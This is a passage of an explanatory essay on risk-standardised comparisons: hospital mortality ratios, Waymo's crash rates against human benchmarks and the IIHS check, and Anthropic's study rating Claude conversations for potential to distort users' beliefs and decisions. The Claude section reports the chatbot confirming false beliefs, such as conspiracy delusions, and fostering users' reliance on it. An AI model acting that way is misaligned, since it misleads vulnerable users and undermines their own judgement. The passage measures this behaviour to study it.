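The drawback is that most of these predictions concern patients the hospital has never treated. A hospital with three heart attack patients gets a predicted death rate for more than 300,000 patients, so the model's assumptions largely determine that rate. Medicare's model assumed that a hospital's quality was unrelated to its number of patients, and pulled the estimates for small hospitals towards the national average. George and colleagues checked the model's predictions by matching 1,302 patients at the smallest hospitals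 with 6,510 similar patients at the largest. The death rate was 28.3% at the smallest hospitals and 19.8% at the largest, but the model had predicted 23.1% and 21.6%.

Their alternative models included the number of patients, and the fullest also included staffing and the ability to perform heart procedures. With direct standardisation, they rated 30 of 4,396 hospitals as having high mortality under Medicare's model and 1,028 under their fullest model. Of the 1,028 hospitals, 906 were in the quarter with the fewest patients. The fullest model is unfair to any small hospital that is better than its peers, because the hospital has too few patients to prove it. George and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest publishing the uncertainty alongside each rate. A model that estimated a new chatbot's safety partly from the record of other small developers would be unfair in the same way.

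Nicholl and colleagues rely less on prediction. Their method, direct risk standardisation, starts from the observation that two hospitals can have very different patients but the same distribution of risk. Older people having planned operations may be as likely to die as younger people arriving as emergencies. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate each patient's risk of death with the same regression that an SMR would use.
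2. Sort all the patients into about ten risk categories, with roughly equal numbers of deaths in each.
3. Calculate each hospital's actual death rate in every category.
4. Average those rates, weighting each category by its share of patients across all the hospitals.

Ten categories leave far fewer gaps than 5,000 combinations. In the English data, the new method produced results very close to the SMRs, which is further evidence that SMRs can rank similar hospitals reasonably well. Conventional direct standardisation, with rescaled weights, did worse. Two of the eight hospitals it rated worst were not among the 40 worst under the new method. In a smaller dataset of nine emergency centres, the new ratios were all within 0.03 of the SMRs, with similar standard errors.

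Direct risk standardisation would give Pouw's two hospitals equal scores if urgent and non-urgent patients fell into separate risk categories. The method guarantees equal scores for equal care only when everyone in a category has the same risk. A hospital might also treat planned patients well and emergencies badly at the same predicted risk, and its rate in that category would still depend on its mix of the two. Very small hospitals may have no patients in some categories. The method also doesn't correct for uneven recording, since a hospital that fails to record illnesses will have patients in the wrong categories. Nicholl and colleagues conclude that the choice of risk model probably matters more than the method of standardisation, and the Medicare ratings support this conclusion.

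Both remedies also need more data than the SMR, because they require each patient's outcome along with that patient's characteristics. Hospitals already report such records to national databases, but outsiders judging an AI system seldom have the equivalent.

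## Waymo's crashes against human drivers on the same streets

Robotaxis are an exception because American regulators require their operators to report crashes, and one operator, Waymo, also publishes its mileage. Waymo's latest data release covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five cities, up to the end of June 2026. Waymo says its cars had 841 fewer crashes with injuries over that distance than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. This is an SMR of 0.18, measured against a human crash rate that Waymo calls a "dynamic benchmark".

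### How the dynamic benchmark works

Robotaxis go where passengers want to go, which is often the busiest part of a city. Earlier comparisons used one human crash rate for each county and ignored this. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, replaced it with a rate that follows Waymo's own routes. All five of them work for Waymo. Their method has four steps:

1. Divide each county into map cells with an average area of about 1.27 square kilometres.
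2. Calculate a human crash rate for each cell, by dividing the number of passenger vehicles in police-reported crashes by the miles people drove there. Freeways don't count.
3. Multiply each cell's human rate by Waymo's miles in that cell, and add up the results.
4. Divide the total by all of Waymo's miles.

If mₛ is Waymo's mileage in cell *s* and λₛ is the human crash rate there:

Dynamic benchmark = Σ (mₛ × λₛ) / Σ mₛ

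The cells are strata, Waymo's miles are the exposure and the human rates are the reference rates, so the top line is the expected count E. When Waymo divides its own crash rate by the benchmark, its total mileage M cancels out:

(O / M) / (E / M) = O / E = SMR

Chen and colleagues applied the method to 21.9 million Waymo miles up to June 2024, using human crash data from 2022. The table shows the dynamic benchmark as a multiple of the county's ordinary crash rate.

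| Type of crash | San Francisco | Maricopa (Phoenix) | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported | 1.38 | 1.14 | 1.21 |
| Any injury | 1.38 | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| Airbag deployed | 1.32 | 1.12 | 1.24 |
| Serious injury or death | 1.47 | 1.20 | 0.99 |
| Death | 1.10 | 1.16 | 0.93 |

The adjustment therefore raised the human benchmark by 10% to 47% in San Francisco and by 12% to 20% in Maricopa County. In Los Angeles, its effect ranged from a 7% reduction to a 34% increase. The figures for deaths are very uncertain because fatal crashes are rare.

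The benchmark is "dynamic" because it changes as the service expands. Most of Waymo's first 100,000 miles in San Francisco were in the Sunset, a neighbourhood with relatively few crashes, and the multiplier there was below 1. It rose above 1 as the cars moved into the busier north-east of the city. In Arizona, Waymo's older minivans drove only in the suburb of Chandler and had a multiplier of 1.01 for police-reported crashes, compared with 1.14 for the newer cars that also served central Phoenix. Comparing the two fleets' crude rates would have penalised the newer cars for driving on streets where crashes are more common.

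The cells can't be much smaller, because police reports often give imprecise locations and the mileage data omit many local roads. Larger cells would hide more of the difference between busy and quiet streets, moving the benchmark back towards the county average. Chen and colleagues left out cells without a human rate, which contained only about 0.01% of Waymo's miles.

### Rebuilding the 82%

Waymo publishes its mileage, its crash rate and the adjusted human crash rate for each city, with rates given per million miles. Multiplying Waymo's mileage by its own rate gives the observed number of crashes with any reported injury, and multiplying it by the human rate gives the expected number.

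| City | Waymo's miles (millions) | Human rate | Expected | Waymo's rate | Observed | SMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 1.95 | 180 | 0.56 | 52 | 0.29 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 6.71 | 553 | 0.67 | 55 | 0.10 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 2.49 | 167 | 0.86 | 58 | 0.35 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.25 | 68 | 0.52 | 11 | 0.16 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 6.44 | 56 | 0.81 | 7 | 0.13 |
| All | 271.3 | 3.77 | 1,024 | 0.67 | 183 | 0.18 |

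The difference between 1,024 and 183 is the 841 crashes in Waymo's announcement. If the human rates are exact, the 95% interval for the overall ratio is about 0.15 to 0.20, so chance cannot explain the result. Using map cells doesn't explain it either. Ordinary county rates would raise the ratio for Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles combined from 0.18 to about 0.24, based on the multipliers that Chen and colleagues found in 2024.

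However, the ratio is three and a half times as high in Los Angeles as in San Francisco, and their intervals (0.26 to 0.44 and 0.07 to 0.13) do not overlap. Waymo reported almost the same pattern in an earlier edition of the data, with reductions of 64% in Los Angeles and 90% in San Francisco. Most of the difference comes from the human crash rate, which is 2.7 times as high in San Francisco as in Los Angeles, while Waymo's rate is only about 1.3 times as high in Los Angeles as in San Francisco.

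As a result, San Francisco supplies 30% of Waymo's miles but 54% of its expected crashes, and it pulls the overall ratio down. Suppose two invented companies each drive 100 million miles and have exactly Waymo's crash rate in each city. One drives 80% of its miles in Los Angeles and 20% in San Francisco, and the other does the reverse:

Mostly Los Angeles: 82 observed / 333 expected = 0.25

Mostly San Francisco: 71 observed / 587 expected = 0.12

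A league table would show the second company as twice as safe, although a passenger in either city would face the same risk with both. This is the same problem as with Pouw's two hospitals, but with real crash rates. A change in where one company drives can also distort its record over time. If Waymo had moved half of its San Francisco miles to Los Angeles, with the same crash rate in each city, its SMR would have been 0.22 instead of 0.18.

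The results also depend on which harm is counted. For crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed, Waymo's ratios are 0.16 in San Francisco and 0.23 in Los Angeles, and the two invented companies would score 0.17 and 0.21. The results may differ by harm because human drivers in San Francisco have 3.5 injury crashes for every airbag crash, compared with 2.0 in Los Angeles and 1.5 in Phoenix. San Francisco's dense streets may produce more slow collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, or its police may record minor injuries more fully.

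### What the map cells leave out

The cells adjust for where people drive but not when. Waymo drove 41% of its San Francisco miles between 6:30 pm and 3 am, compared with 24% for human drivers, and human crash rates are higher at night. Chen and colleagues could adjust for this only in San Francisco, using human mileage from 2016. The adjustment raised the benchmark by 5% for injury crashes and 16% for airbag crashes, and lowered it by 2% for deaths. They had to adjust for time and place separately because no data broke down human mileage by both.

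A newer Waymo study, *Do time of day and day of week matter*, adjusts jointly for where and when Waymo drives. People driving at the same times and places would have crash rates 1.41 to 1.71 times as high as those of drivers overall. Against that benchmark, Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes and 90% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. Leaving out the time of day therefore doesn't seem to have made Waymo look safer than it is.

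Weather could bias the comparison in Waymo's favour. Waymo's cars stop operating in very heavy rain, fog or blowing sand, while some people keep driving. The human rates include those hours, and the mileage data needed to exclude them don't exist. Such weather is uncommon in the cities Waymo serves, so the effect is probably small. It would matter more in a city with long winters.

The benchmark also averages over all drivers, including drunk, tired and distracted ones. The average driver is the right reference for Waymo's stated aim of measuring its effect on the status quo. A sober, careful driver would want to know how Waymo compares with drivers like them, but that requires the number of miles that sober drivers cover, which nobody records. Waymo also gives missing mileage data as its reason for not comparing itself with taxi or ride-hailing drivers, who do the most similar work.

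The comparison also leaves out two changes over time. The data files listed in Waymo's release notes (Waymo, 2025) still used a 2022 human benchmark for driving up to June 2025. If human drivers have become safer since 2022, the expected crash count is too high. Waymo's software has also changed, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026), a paper on insurance, treats each release as a possible sudden change in risk. Waymo says that splitting its record by version would leave too few crashes to analyse. Its mileage is growing so fast that recent versions already make up much of the record. Over a third of the miles in the four cities it has served longest date from the first half of 2026.

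### Counting crashes the same way

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American regulator, requires robotaxi companies to report even minor crashes, but people often don't report theirs. NHTSA estimates that 60% of crashes with only property damage and 32% of crashes with injuries are not reported to the police. Waymo therefore raises the human rate for injury crashes to allow for the unreported 32%. If Waymo does this by dividing by 0.68, the correction makes up nearly a third of the expected count. Without the correction, the expected count would be 696 and the SMR would be 0.26.

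Some correction is clearly necessary, but its size is uncertain. The correction is a national estimate combined from several sources, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ between cities and that it can't easily calculate a margin of error. Outcomes that don't use the correction provide the best evidence that the result doesn't depend on it. The SMR for airbag crashes is also 0.18. For crashes with serious or fatal injuries it is 0.05, with about three observed and 58 expected. So few crashes make the ratio imprecise, but even the upper limit of its exact Poisson interval is only about 0.15.

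Waymo's crash rate counts its own vehicles, so the human rate must count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. In 2022 the United States had 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Using the crash figure would make a robotaxi fleet with exactly average safety look about 1.8 times as dangerous as human drivers.

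Problems like these led researchers from Waymo, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and elsewhere to publish a checklist for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation, or RAVE. Under RAVE, studies should match the automated vehicles and their benchmark on the definition of a crash, the roads, the location and the operating conditions. It also recommends stating crashes per mile instead of miles per crash. In its example, one system drives 1 million miles per crash against a benchmark of 750,000, and another drives 500,000 against 250,000. Both drive 250,000 more miles per crash than their benchmarks, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile and the second has 50% fewer. Waymo has published an assessment of its own methods against the checklist.

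Insurance claims allow a comparison that doesn't depend on police reports. Di Lillo and colleagues, in a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, used the claims that other people made against drivers. They calculated the human claim rate for each zip code and weighted the zip codes by Waymo's miles, so this is indirect standardisation too. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury, which were 88% and 92% fewer than expected. The reductions were almost as large against newer cars with modern safety features (86% and 90%). The weakness is that human claims are counted in the zip code where the policyholder lives, even though Waymo's miles are counted where its cars drive, so a commuter from a quiet suburb who crashes downtown raises the suburb's rate.

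### Empty cars

A robotaxi may be empty while it drives to its next passenger, whereas a human-driven car always has a driver who could be injured. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a passenger. These empty miles lower the number of injuries without making the driving any better.

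Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured the effect of empty cars across several robotaxi companies. Someone was hurt in 14% of crashes involving empty robotaxis, 44% of those involving robotaxis with passengers, and 66% of those involving human drivers. Empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap in injury frequency between robotaxi and human crashes. As a rough check, if all of Waymo's crashes had caused injuries as often as those with passengers, its SMR would rise from 0.18 to about 0.28. Removing the underreporting correction as well would raise it to about 0.41, still less than half the human rate.

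Waymo answers that its figures include injuries to anyone involved, including pedestrians and people in other cars, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. The airbag result is a good reply because it shows a similar reduction and doesn't depend on passengers.

The comparison also depends on whether empty miles count as exposure. A robotaxi may have to drive several extra miles to reach its passenger, which someone driving their own car to work does not. If half of Waymo's miles everywhere are empty, its injury crashes per mile with a passenger are about 0.36 times the human rate per mile. That figure is more relevant to whether replacing private car trips with robotaxi trips would reduce injuries.

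### An independent check

In July 2026 the IIHS, a research body funded by car insurers, published its own comparison, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). To account for underreporting by human drivers, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger removed minor crashes from the robotaxis' total rather than adding unreported crashes to the human total. They read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, ignoring damage to expensive sensors. They judged 159 definitely or possibly reportable, and 64 of these involved Waymo cars without a human driver.

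Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. Their crash rate was 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas, a reduction of 68%. Both are crude rates, not adjusted for how the miles divide between cities. Indirect standardisation using the city figures gives an expected count of 192 crashes and an SMR of 0.33. Direct standardisation, using the human drivers' mix of miles, gives 0.32, although about 12% of the weight goes to Austin's rate, which is based on just two crashes. The three methods give nearly the same ratio, so differences between cities didn't distort the 68% reduction.

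The judgement about which crashes were reportable is a weaker point. Some police involvement appears in the federal records for about 90, or 16%, of the crashes that the researchers judged unreportable. Adding them would increase the total from 159 to about 250. If Waymo's driverless crashes rose in proportion, its SMR would be about 0.53. That is probably too high, since police may take more interest in a crash when one of the cars has no driver. Teoh and colleagues consider their method conservative, because police involvement appears in the records for only 68% of the crashes they were sure a person would report.

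The results by city differ greatly from Waymo's. Teoh and colleagues found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, where Waymo reports its largest reduction in injury crashes. Streetsblog's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the difference. The IIHS figures support this. Injuries occurred in 53% of San Francisco's recorded human crashes, compared with 29% of Phoenix's, and Chen and colleagues note that some Californian police forces report few or no crashes without injuries. The missing crashes would make San Francisco's human drivers look safer than they are.

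Looking only at injury crashes removes most of this problem. The next table compares the two sources, with human rates per million miles.

| City | Human rate, Waymo | Human rate, IIHS | SMR, Waymo | SMR, IIHS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.36 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 1.28 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.75 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| All cities studied | 3.77 | 1.51 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

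The IIHS ratios are nearly constant, though they are based on only 14 Waymo crashes. The two sources give nearly the same overall ratio, even though they cover different periods and define crashes differently. They differ on which city is Waymo's best because they use different human rates, especially for San Francisco.

Waymo's reference rate for San Francisco is more than five times the IIHS rate. The underreporting correction and the map cells together explain a factor of about two. Most of the rest probably comes from the area covered, because the IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other places around the bay, while Waymo's cars stayed mostly within the city. Waymo's reference is closer to the streets its cars use, but the IIHS reference is simpler, and Waymo had no part in choosing it. Conclusions about Waymo's relative safety in the two Californian cities would be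 premature until someone explains the gap.

According to Streetsblog, Waymo welcomed the study as confirmation of its own research. That is a fair reading of the overall reduction in crashes. Teoh and colleagues add that a lower crash rate than humans doesn't in itself make a robotaxi "safe", and that their result may not apply to new cities or other companies.

### Comparing Waymo with other operators

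Nobody can yet calculate an SMR for Waymo's competitors. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily releases its driverless mileage. Teoh and colleagues found 50 possibly reportable crashes for Cruise, which stopped driverless operations in October 2023, and 10 for Zoox, compared with 89 for Waymo. These counts aren't adjusted for mileage, so they don't show which company's cars are safer.

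Jang compared the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage. Single-vehicle crashes made up a much smaller share of robotaxi crashes than of human ones, between 0.19 and 0.56 times as large depending on the definitions. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path also made up a smaller share. But a company could lower its share of single-vehicle crashes by having more crashes of every other kind, so this approach can describe how robotaxis crash but cannot rank their safety.

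The companies also complete the federal forms differently. For crashes without a human driver on board, Waymo entered the operator as "none", while Cruise entered a remote operator. Jang found that selecting "none" for 2021 to 2024 gives 456 crashes, of which 455 are Waymo's. Towing is also a misleading sign of severity, because it partly reflects company policy. In 791 crashes only the robotaxi was towed, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle was, because companies recover cars that can't resume driving themselves even when the damage is slight.

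Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that this is a general problem with data from deployed AI systems. Regulators collect crash reports to find defects, and the reports can do that well without supporting a comparison between companies. A valid comparison also needs matching exposure, operating conditions and rules for recording harm. Lin and colleagues suggest deciding first what to claim and then what evidence the claim requires, ideally before deployment, because a company can't recover data it never logged.

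They also describe a tension between access to data and independence. Waymo could build its benchmark because it had its own mileage, but it also has an interest in the result. They don't want to exclude companies from evaluation, since outsiders often lack the data to do it alone, so they recommend openness about methods, outside audits and independent replication. Waymo does more to support this than its competitors by publishing its miles and the human crash counts for each map cell, which lets outsiders recalculate the benchmark.

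If competitors published their miles by cell, anyone could calculate their SMRs. A fair ranking would also require the location of each crash, because each company's SMR is weighted by its own mix of streets. With those locations, analysts could apply every company's rates to the same mix. Most cells would have no injury crashes, but Chen and colleagues have already sorted cells into ten groups by their human crash rate. Analysts could use those groups as the risk categories in Nicholl's direct risk standardisation, calculating each company's crash rate in every group and averaging the rates with common weights.

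## Claude conversations and what people use them for

Chatbots have no map cells, but what people use them for can serve as a set of strata. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, rated 1,499,397 conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, the consumer service for the chatbot Claude. Sharma and McCain were working for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, when they carried out the study. The researchers looked for conversations with the potential to distort a user's view of the world or hand over the user's judgement to the chatbot. They distinguish three kinds:

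- **Reality distortion potential:** Claude confirms false beliefs or fails to challenge them, for example by agreeing that a user's family and the government are conspiring against them.
- **Value judgement distortion potential:** the user relies on Claude for moral verdicts, such as whether a partner is "toxic".
- **Action distortion potential:** the user hands over personal decisions, for example by asking Claude to write a break-up message and sending it unchanged.

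### How the study rated conversations

A cheap model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as plain coding help, and those in which the user had malicious aims. That left 110,233 conversations, or 7.35% of the original set. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation none, mild, moderate or severe for each of the three kinds of distortion. It also rated four conditions that might make distortion more likely, including the user's vulnerability and attachment to Claude.

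To check Opus, a person rated 50 English-language conversations on all seven scales. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. A one-level difference can matter a lot, because moderate reality distortion potential is about five times as common as severe.

The rarest ratings are the hardest to check. About 1,140 conversations received a severe rating for reality distortion. If Opus wrongly gave that rating to one in every 190 conversations it read, half of the 1,140 would be false alarms. A test on 50 conversations is far too small to reveal such an error rate. The cheap model, by contrast, misses some cases. In a test on 5,000 conversations, it discarded 12% of those that the full ratings marked as moderate or severe for at least one kind of distortion.

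These errors cancel out in a comparison of two chatbots only if the raters make them equally often on both. Sharma and colleagues published their prompts so that other companies could repeat the ratings on their own products. The table shows approximate results for Claude, based on figures from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
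| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, not just the potential for it. In 0.048% of conversations, they found signs that a user had adopted a false belief, and in 0.018%, signs that a user had acted on Claude's guidance and regretted it. The true figures are probably higher, since someone who regrets sending a message may never return to tell Claude.

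### Rates by domain of use

The paper gives the rates for each domain of use only in a chart. The rounded values below come from the written description of that chart in Anthropic's summary. They cover moderate or severe potential of any kind, so they are not rates of the 1-in-1,300 outcome.

| Domain | Moderate or severe potential | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Relationships and lifestyle | 9.5% | under 8% |
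| Society and culture | 6.2% | under 8% |
| Healthcare and wellness | 5.6% | under 8% |
| Legal and government | 3% | under 8% |
| Business and finance | 1.2% | 26% |
| Creative arts | under 1% | 14% |
| Education and career | under 1% | 38% |
| Entertainment and media | under 1% | under 8% |
| Other | under 1% | under 8% |
| Science and technology | under 1% | 17% |
| Software development | near 0% | 40% |

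The paper's text gives slightly lower rates for the top three, at about 8%, 5% and 5%. The ranking also depends on which outcome is measured. Signs that distortion had actually occurred were most common in society and culture (0.65%), followed by relationships and lifestyle (0.57%).

The five largest domains add up to 135% of conversations because one conversation can belong to several domains. Standardisation requires each conversation to fall in exactly one stratum. Claude's SMR against its own rates should be 1, but if flagged conversations belonged to 1.5 domains on average, the expected count would be 1.5 times too high and Claude's SMR would be 0.67. Assigning each conversation to a single main domain would solve this, as would treating each combination of domains as a separate stratum.

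### An expected count for ChatGPT's mix

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) classified a sample of use up to July 2025. Practical guidance (28.3%), writing (28.1%) and seeking information (21.3%) made up nearly 80% of it. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages. Programming accounted for only 4.2%, whereas software development accounted for about 40% of Claude's conversations.

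Applying Claude's rates to this mix gives the number of flagged conversations to expect from a second system that people use as they use ChatGPT, if it handled each domain as Claude does. The two sets of categories don't match, so the calculation rests on several assumptions:

1. Shares of messages equal shares of conversations. If personal conversations run longer than others, this overstates their share.
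2. The mix from mid-2025 still applied in December 2025, when the researchers sampled Claude.
3. Tutoring is 10.2% of messages, and a third of the remaining practical guidance is about health. OpenAI's category for practical guidance also includes how-to advice and creative ideas.
4. All writing has Claude's rate for business and finance.
5. Programming has a rate of zero, and everything without a better match has a rate of 0.5%, the middle of the "under 1%" range.
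6. Claude's rate for a domain applies to conversations that belong to that domain alone.
7. Within each domain, the two systems' users are equally vulnerable and ask for similar things.

| ChatGPT topic | Claude domain | Conversations | Rate | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relationships and personal reflection | Relationships and lifestyle | 1,900 | 9.5% | 181 |
| Health and self-care | Healthcare and wellness | 6,000 | 5.6% | 336 |
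| Writing | Business and finance | 28,100 | 1.2% | 337 |
| Seeking information | Other | 21,300 | 0.5% | 107 |
| Tutoring and teaching | Education and career | 10,200 | 0.5% | 51 |
| Other practical guidance | Other | 12,100 | 0.5% | 61 |
| Programming | Software development | 4,200 | 0% | 0 |
| Everything else | Other | 16,200 | 0.5% | 81 |
| All | | 100,000 | | about 1,150 |

The rounding affects the expected count, which would be about 850 if the 0.5% rates were really zero and about 1,450 if they were 1%. Using the paper's lower figures for relationships and health would reduce the expected count only to about 1,090.

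The fourth and fifth assumptions are the weakest, because OpenAI sorts many conversations by what the user wants done, while Anthropic sorts them by subject. A request to draft a message to an ex-partner counts as writing for OpenAI, but would probably fall under relationships for Anthropic. Such requests are central to the study because ready-made scripts were the most common form of action distortion potential, and these scripts most often concerned personal relationships. Similarly, in a four-country study with the same main title as the earlier paper, *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) point out that seeking information covers everything from symptoms to celebrity trivia.

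Suppose that 5,000 of the writing conversations are really about relationships, and 5,000 of the searches for information are about society and culture. The expected count rises from about 1,150 to 1,850. If the second system had 1,500 flagged conversations, its SMR would fall from 1.30 to 0.81, so relabelling a tenth of the conversations would make it look 19% better than Claude instead of 30% worse. An SMR based on published categories is therefore too sensitive to labelling to rank the two companies' chatbots. A usable comparison would require one classifier to sort both systems' conversations into the same domains.

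The measured mix of uses can also depend on how the data are collected and classified. Chatterji and colleagues found that over 70% of ChatGPT use was unrelated to work, but *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) found that most of its 37,845 conversations were work-related. That study counted academic requests as work. Its data come from WildChat, which gave people free access to chatbots in return for their transcripts, so WildChat's users may not be typical.

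Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 paid online workers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Between 55% and 64% of the conversations in each country were for personal use. They also looked for topics outside OpenAI's categories, and found religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan and self-reflection in Brazil. Using one global mix of uses would give the wrong expected count for any of these countries.

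Mixes also go out of date. In the year to mid-2025, writing fell from 34% of ChatGPT messages to 24%. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that images and other media had reached 7.8% of messages by the second quarter of 2026, after the release of a new image generator. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) extends to September 2026 but leaves out business accounts and the coding agent Codex, so an analyst who used it for all of OpenAI's products would understate low-risk technical work.

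### Scaling Claude's rates to a larger chatbot

Sharma and colleagues use their rates to estimate how many people could be affected. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, they calculate:

100,000,000 × 0.076% = 76,000 conversations with severe reality distortion potential

The 100 million is hypothetical. ChatGPT appears only in a footnote, which cites its more than 800 million weekly users to support the claim that the figure is conservative. It probably is, judging by the title of United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. If an average conversation contained five messages, ChatGPT would have 500 million conversations a day, and the same rate would give 380,000.

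The volume is easier to correct than the rate. The calculation applies Claude's crude rate to the larger chatbot, which assumes that the chatbot has the same mix of uses as Claude and is equally safe in each. Sharma and colleagues expect rates to differ substantially between companies because their models and users differ.

The share of conversations about software could substantially affect the overall harm rate. If software conversations never involve severe reality distortion and Claude's other uses keep their relative shares, reducing software from 40% of conversations to 4.2% raises the estimated number of severe cases per 100 million conversations from 76,000 to 76,000 × 95.8 / 60, or about 121,000.

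Claude's other uses occur in different proportions from ChatGPT's, so the matched categories offer a second estimate. Between 0.9% and 1.9% of Claude's conversations had moderate or severe potential of some kind, depending on how often the three kinds occurred together. The two ways of matching gave expected rates of 1.15% and 1.85% for ChatGPT's mix, so the correction could raise or lower the estimate. If severe reality distortion varies between domains in the same proportions as the combined rates, the estimate could be anywhere from about 46,000 to 156,000.

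### Splitting a rise into mix and rates

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues studied trends in conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. They sampled over 500,000 of these from October 2024 to November 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common over this period, especially after May 2025.

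Part of the rise could come from changes in what people discussed. The six domains with the highest rates all grew as a share of rated conversations, while software development shrank. But distortion potential also became more common within the high-risk domains, so the change in topics can't explain the whole rise.

In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to divide such a change between the two causes. Let pᵢ be the share of conversations in stratum i and hᵢ the harm rate there, with a prime (′) marking the later period. The change in the crude rate is the sum of two parts:

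Part from mix = Σ (pᵢ′ − pᵢ) × (hᵢ + hᵢ′) / 2

Part from rates = Σ (hᵢ′ − hᵢ) × (pᵢ + pᵢ′) / 2

Each part multiplies the change in one quantity by the average of the other. Here is an invented example with two strata.

| | Earlier share | Earlier rate | Later share | Later rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal topics | 10% | 4% | 20% | 6% |
| Everything else | 90% | 0.5% | 80% | 0.5% |
| Crude rate | | 0.85% | | 1.60% |

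The crude rate rises by 0.75 percentage points:

Part from mix: 0.10 × 5 − 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.45 points

Part from rates: 2 × 0.15 + 0 × 0.85 = 0.30 points

The shift towards personal topics therefore accounts for 60% of the rise. Indirect standardisation, with the earlier rates as the reference, gives an expected rate of 1.20% for the later mix, so the SMR is 1.60 / 1.20 = 1.33. This attributes 0.35 percentage points of the rise to mix and 0.40 to rates. The methods differ because personal topics became both more common and riskier, which added 0.20 points that neither change would have caused alone. Kitagawa's method splits these points equally between mix and rates, while the SMR assigns them all to rates.

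Applying Kitagawa's method to Claude would require each domain's share and rate at the start and end of the period, with each conversation assigned to only one domain. Anthropic probably has most of this data, because the study correlates monthly popularity with monthly rates for 20 domains. The paper charts the shares of all domains but gives detailed trends in rates for only six.

Even with those numbers, the result would describe only conversations that users chose to rate. These differ greatly from ordinary traffic. The screening model passed about 22% of them for full rating, compared with 7% of the main sample. As Claude improves at coding, fewer people may complain about failed code, and personal conversations will then make up a larger share of the ratings even if people use Claude exactly as before. Kitagawa's method would count this as a change in mix. Anthropic could correct the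 shares with monthly totals of all conversations by domain, which it could store without keeping the conversations. Correcting the rates would also require knowing how often users rate flagged and unflagged conversations in each domain.

A rise within domains could still have several causes. The sharp increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but rates kept rising gradually for months. Signs of vulnerability also rose, perhaps because more vulnerable people began giving feedback or because users became more willing to disclose their problems. Comparing models within the same domain and month would help, but people choose their models, so each model's users may differ. Randomly assigning models to users would show whether the newer models caused the rise.

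### When the chatbot influences the mix

Adjusting for domain assumes that users choose the topics, but a chatbot can also introduce new ones. For example, it might ask a programmer about their evening, remember the answer and ask again the next day.

A randomised trial provides some evidence that a chatbot's design affects how people use it. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) assigned people to different versions of ChatGPT. Among those free to talk about anything, users of an engaging voice mode were significantly more likely to make small talk. They also asked fewer factual questions than people given set tasks, but this result is less relevant because it partly reflects the tasks.

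Other studies show topics changing as people keep using a chatbot. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that participants began with a narrow set of uses and gradually raised more sensitive subjects, such as health and mental health. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that people increasingly used ChatGPT to express their feelings and views. Over three years, such conversations rose from a small percentage of the total to about 20% or more in all four countries studied, and their share also grew within individual users' histories. These studies can't separate the effect of the product from that of growing familiarity, but they suggest that topics aren't fixed characteristics of users.

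The adjustment can hide the effect of a design that changes what people talk about. In an invented example, a plain chatbot and an engaging one each have a million conversations with similar users. Both match the reference rates of 9.5% for relationships and 0.5% for everything else. The engaging design shifts a tenth of all its conversations from other subjects to relationships.

| | Plain chatbot | Engaging chatbot |
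|---|---|---|
| Relationship conversations | 50,000 | 150,000 |
| Other conversations | 950,000 | 850,000 |
| Flagged conversations | 9,500 | 18,500 |
| Expected count | 9,500 | 18,500 |
| SMR | 1.00 | 1.00 |

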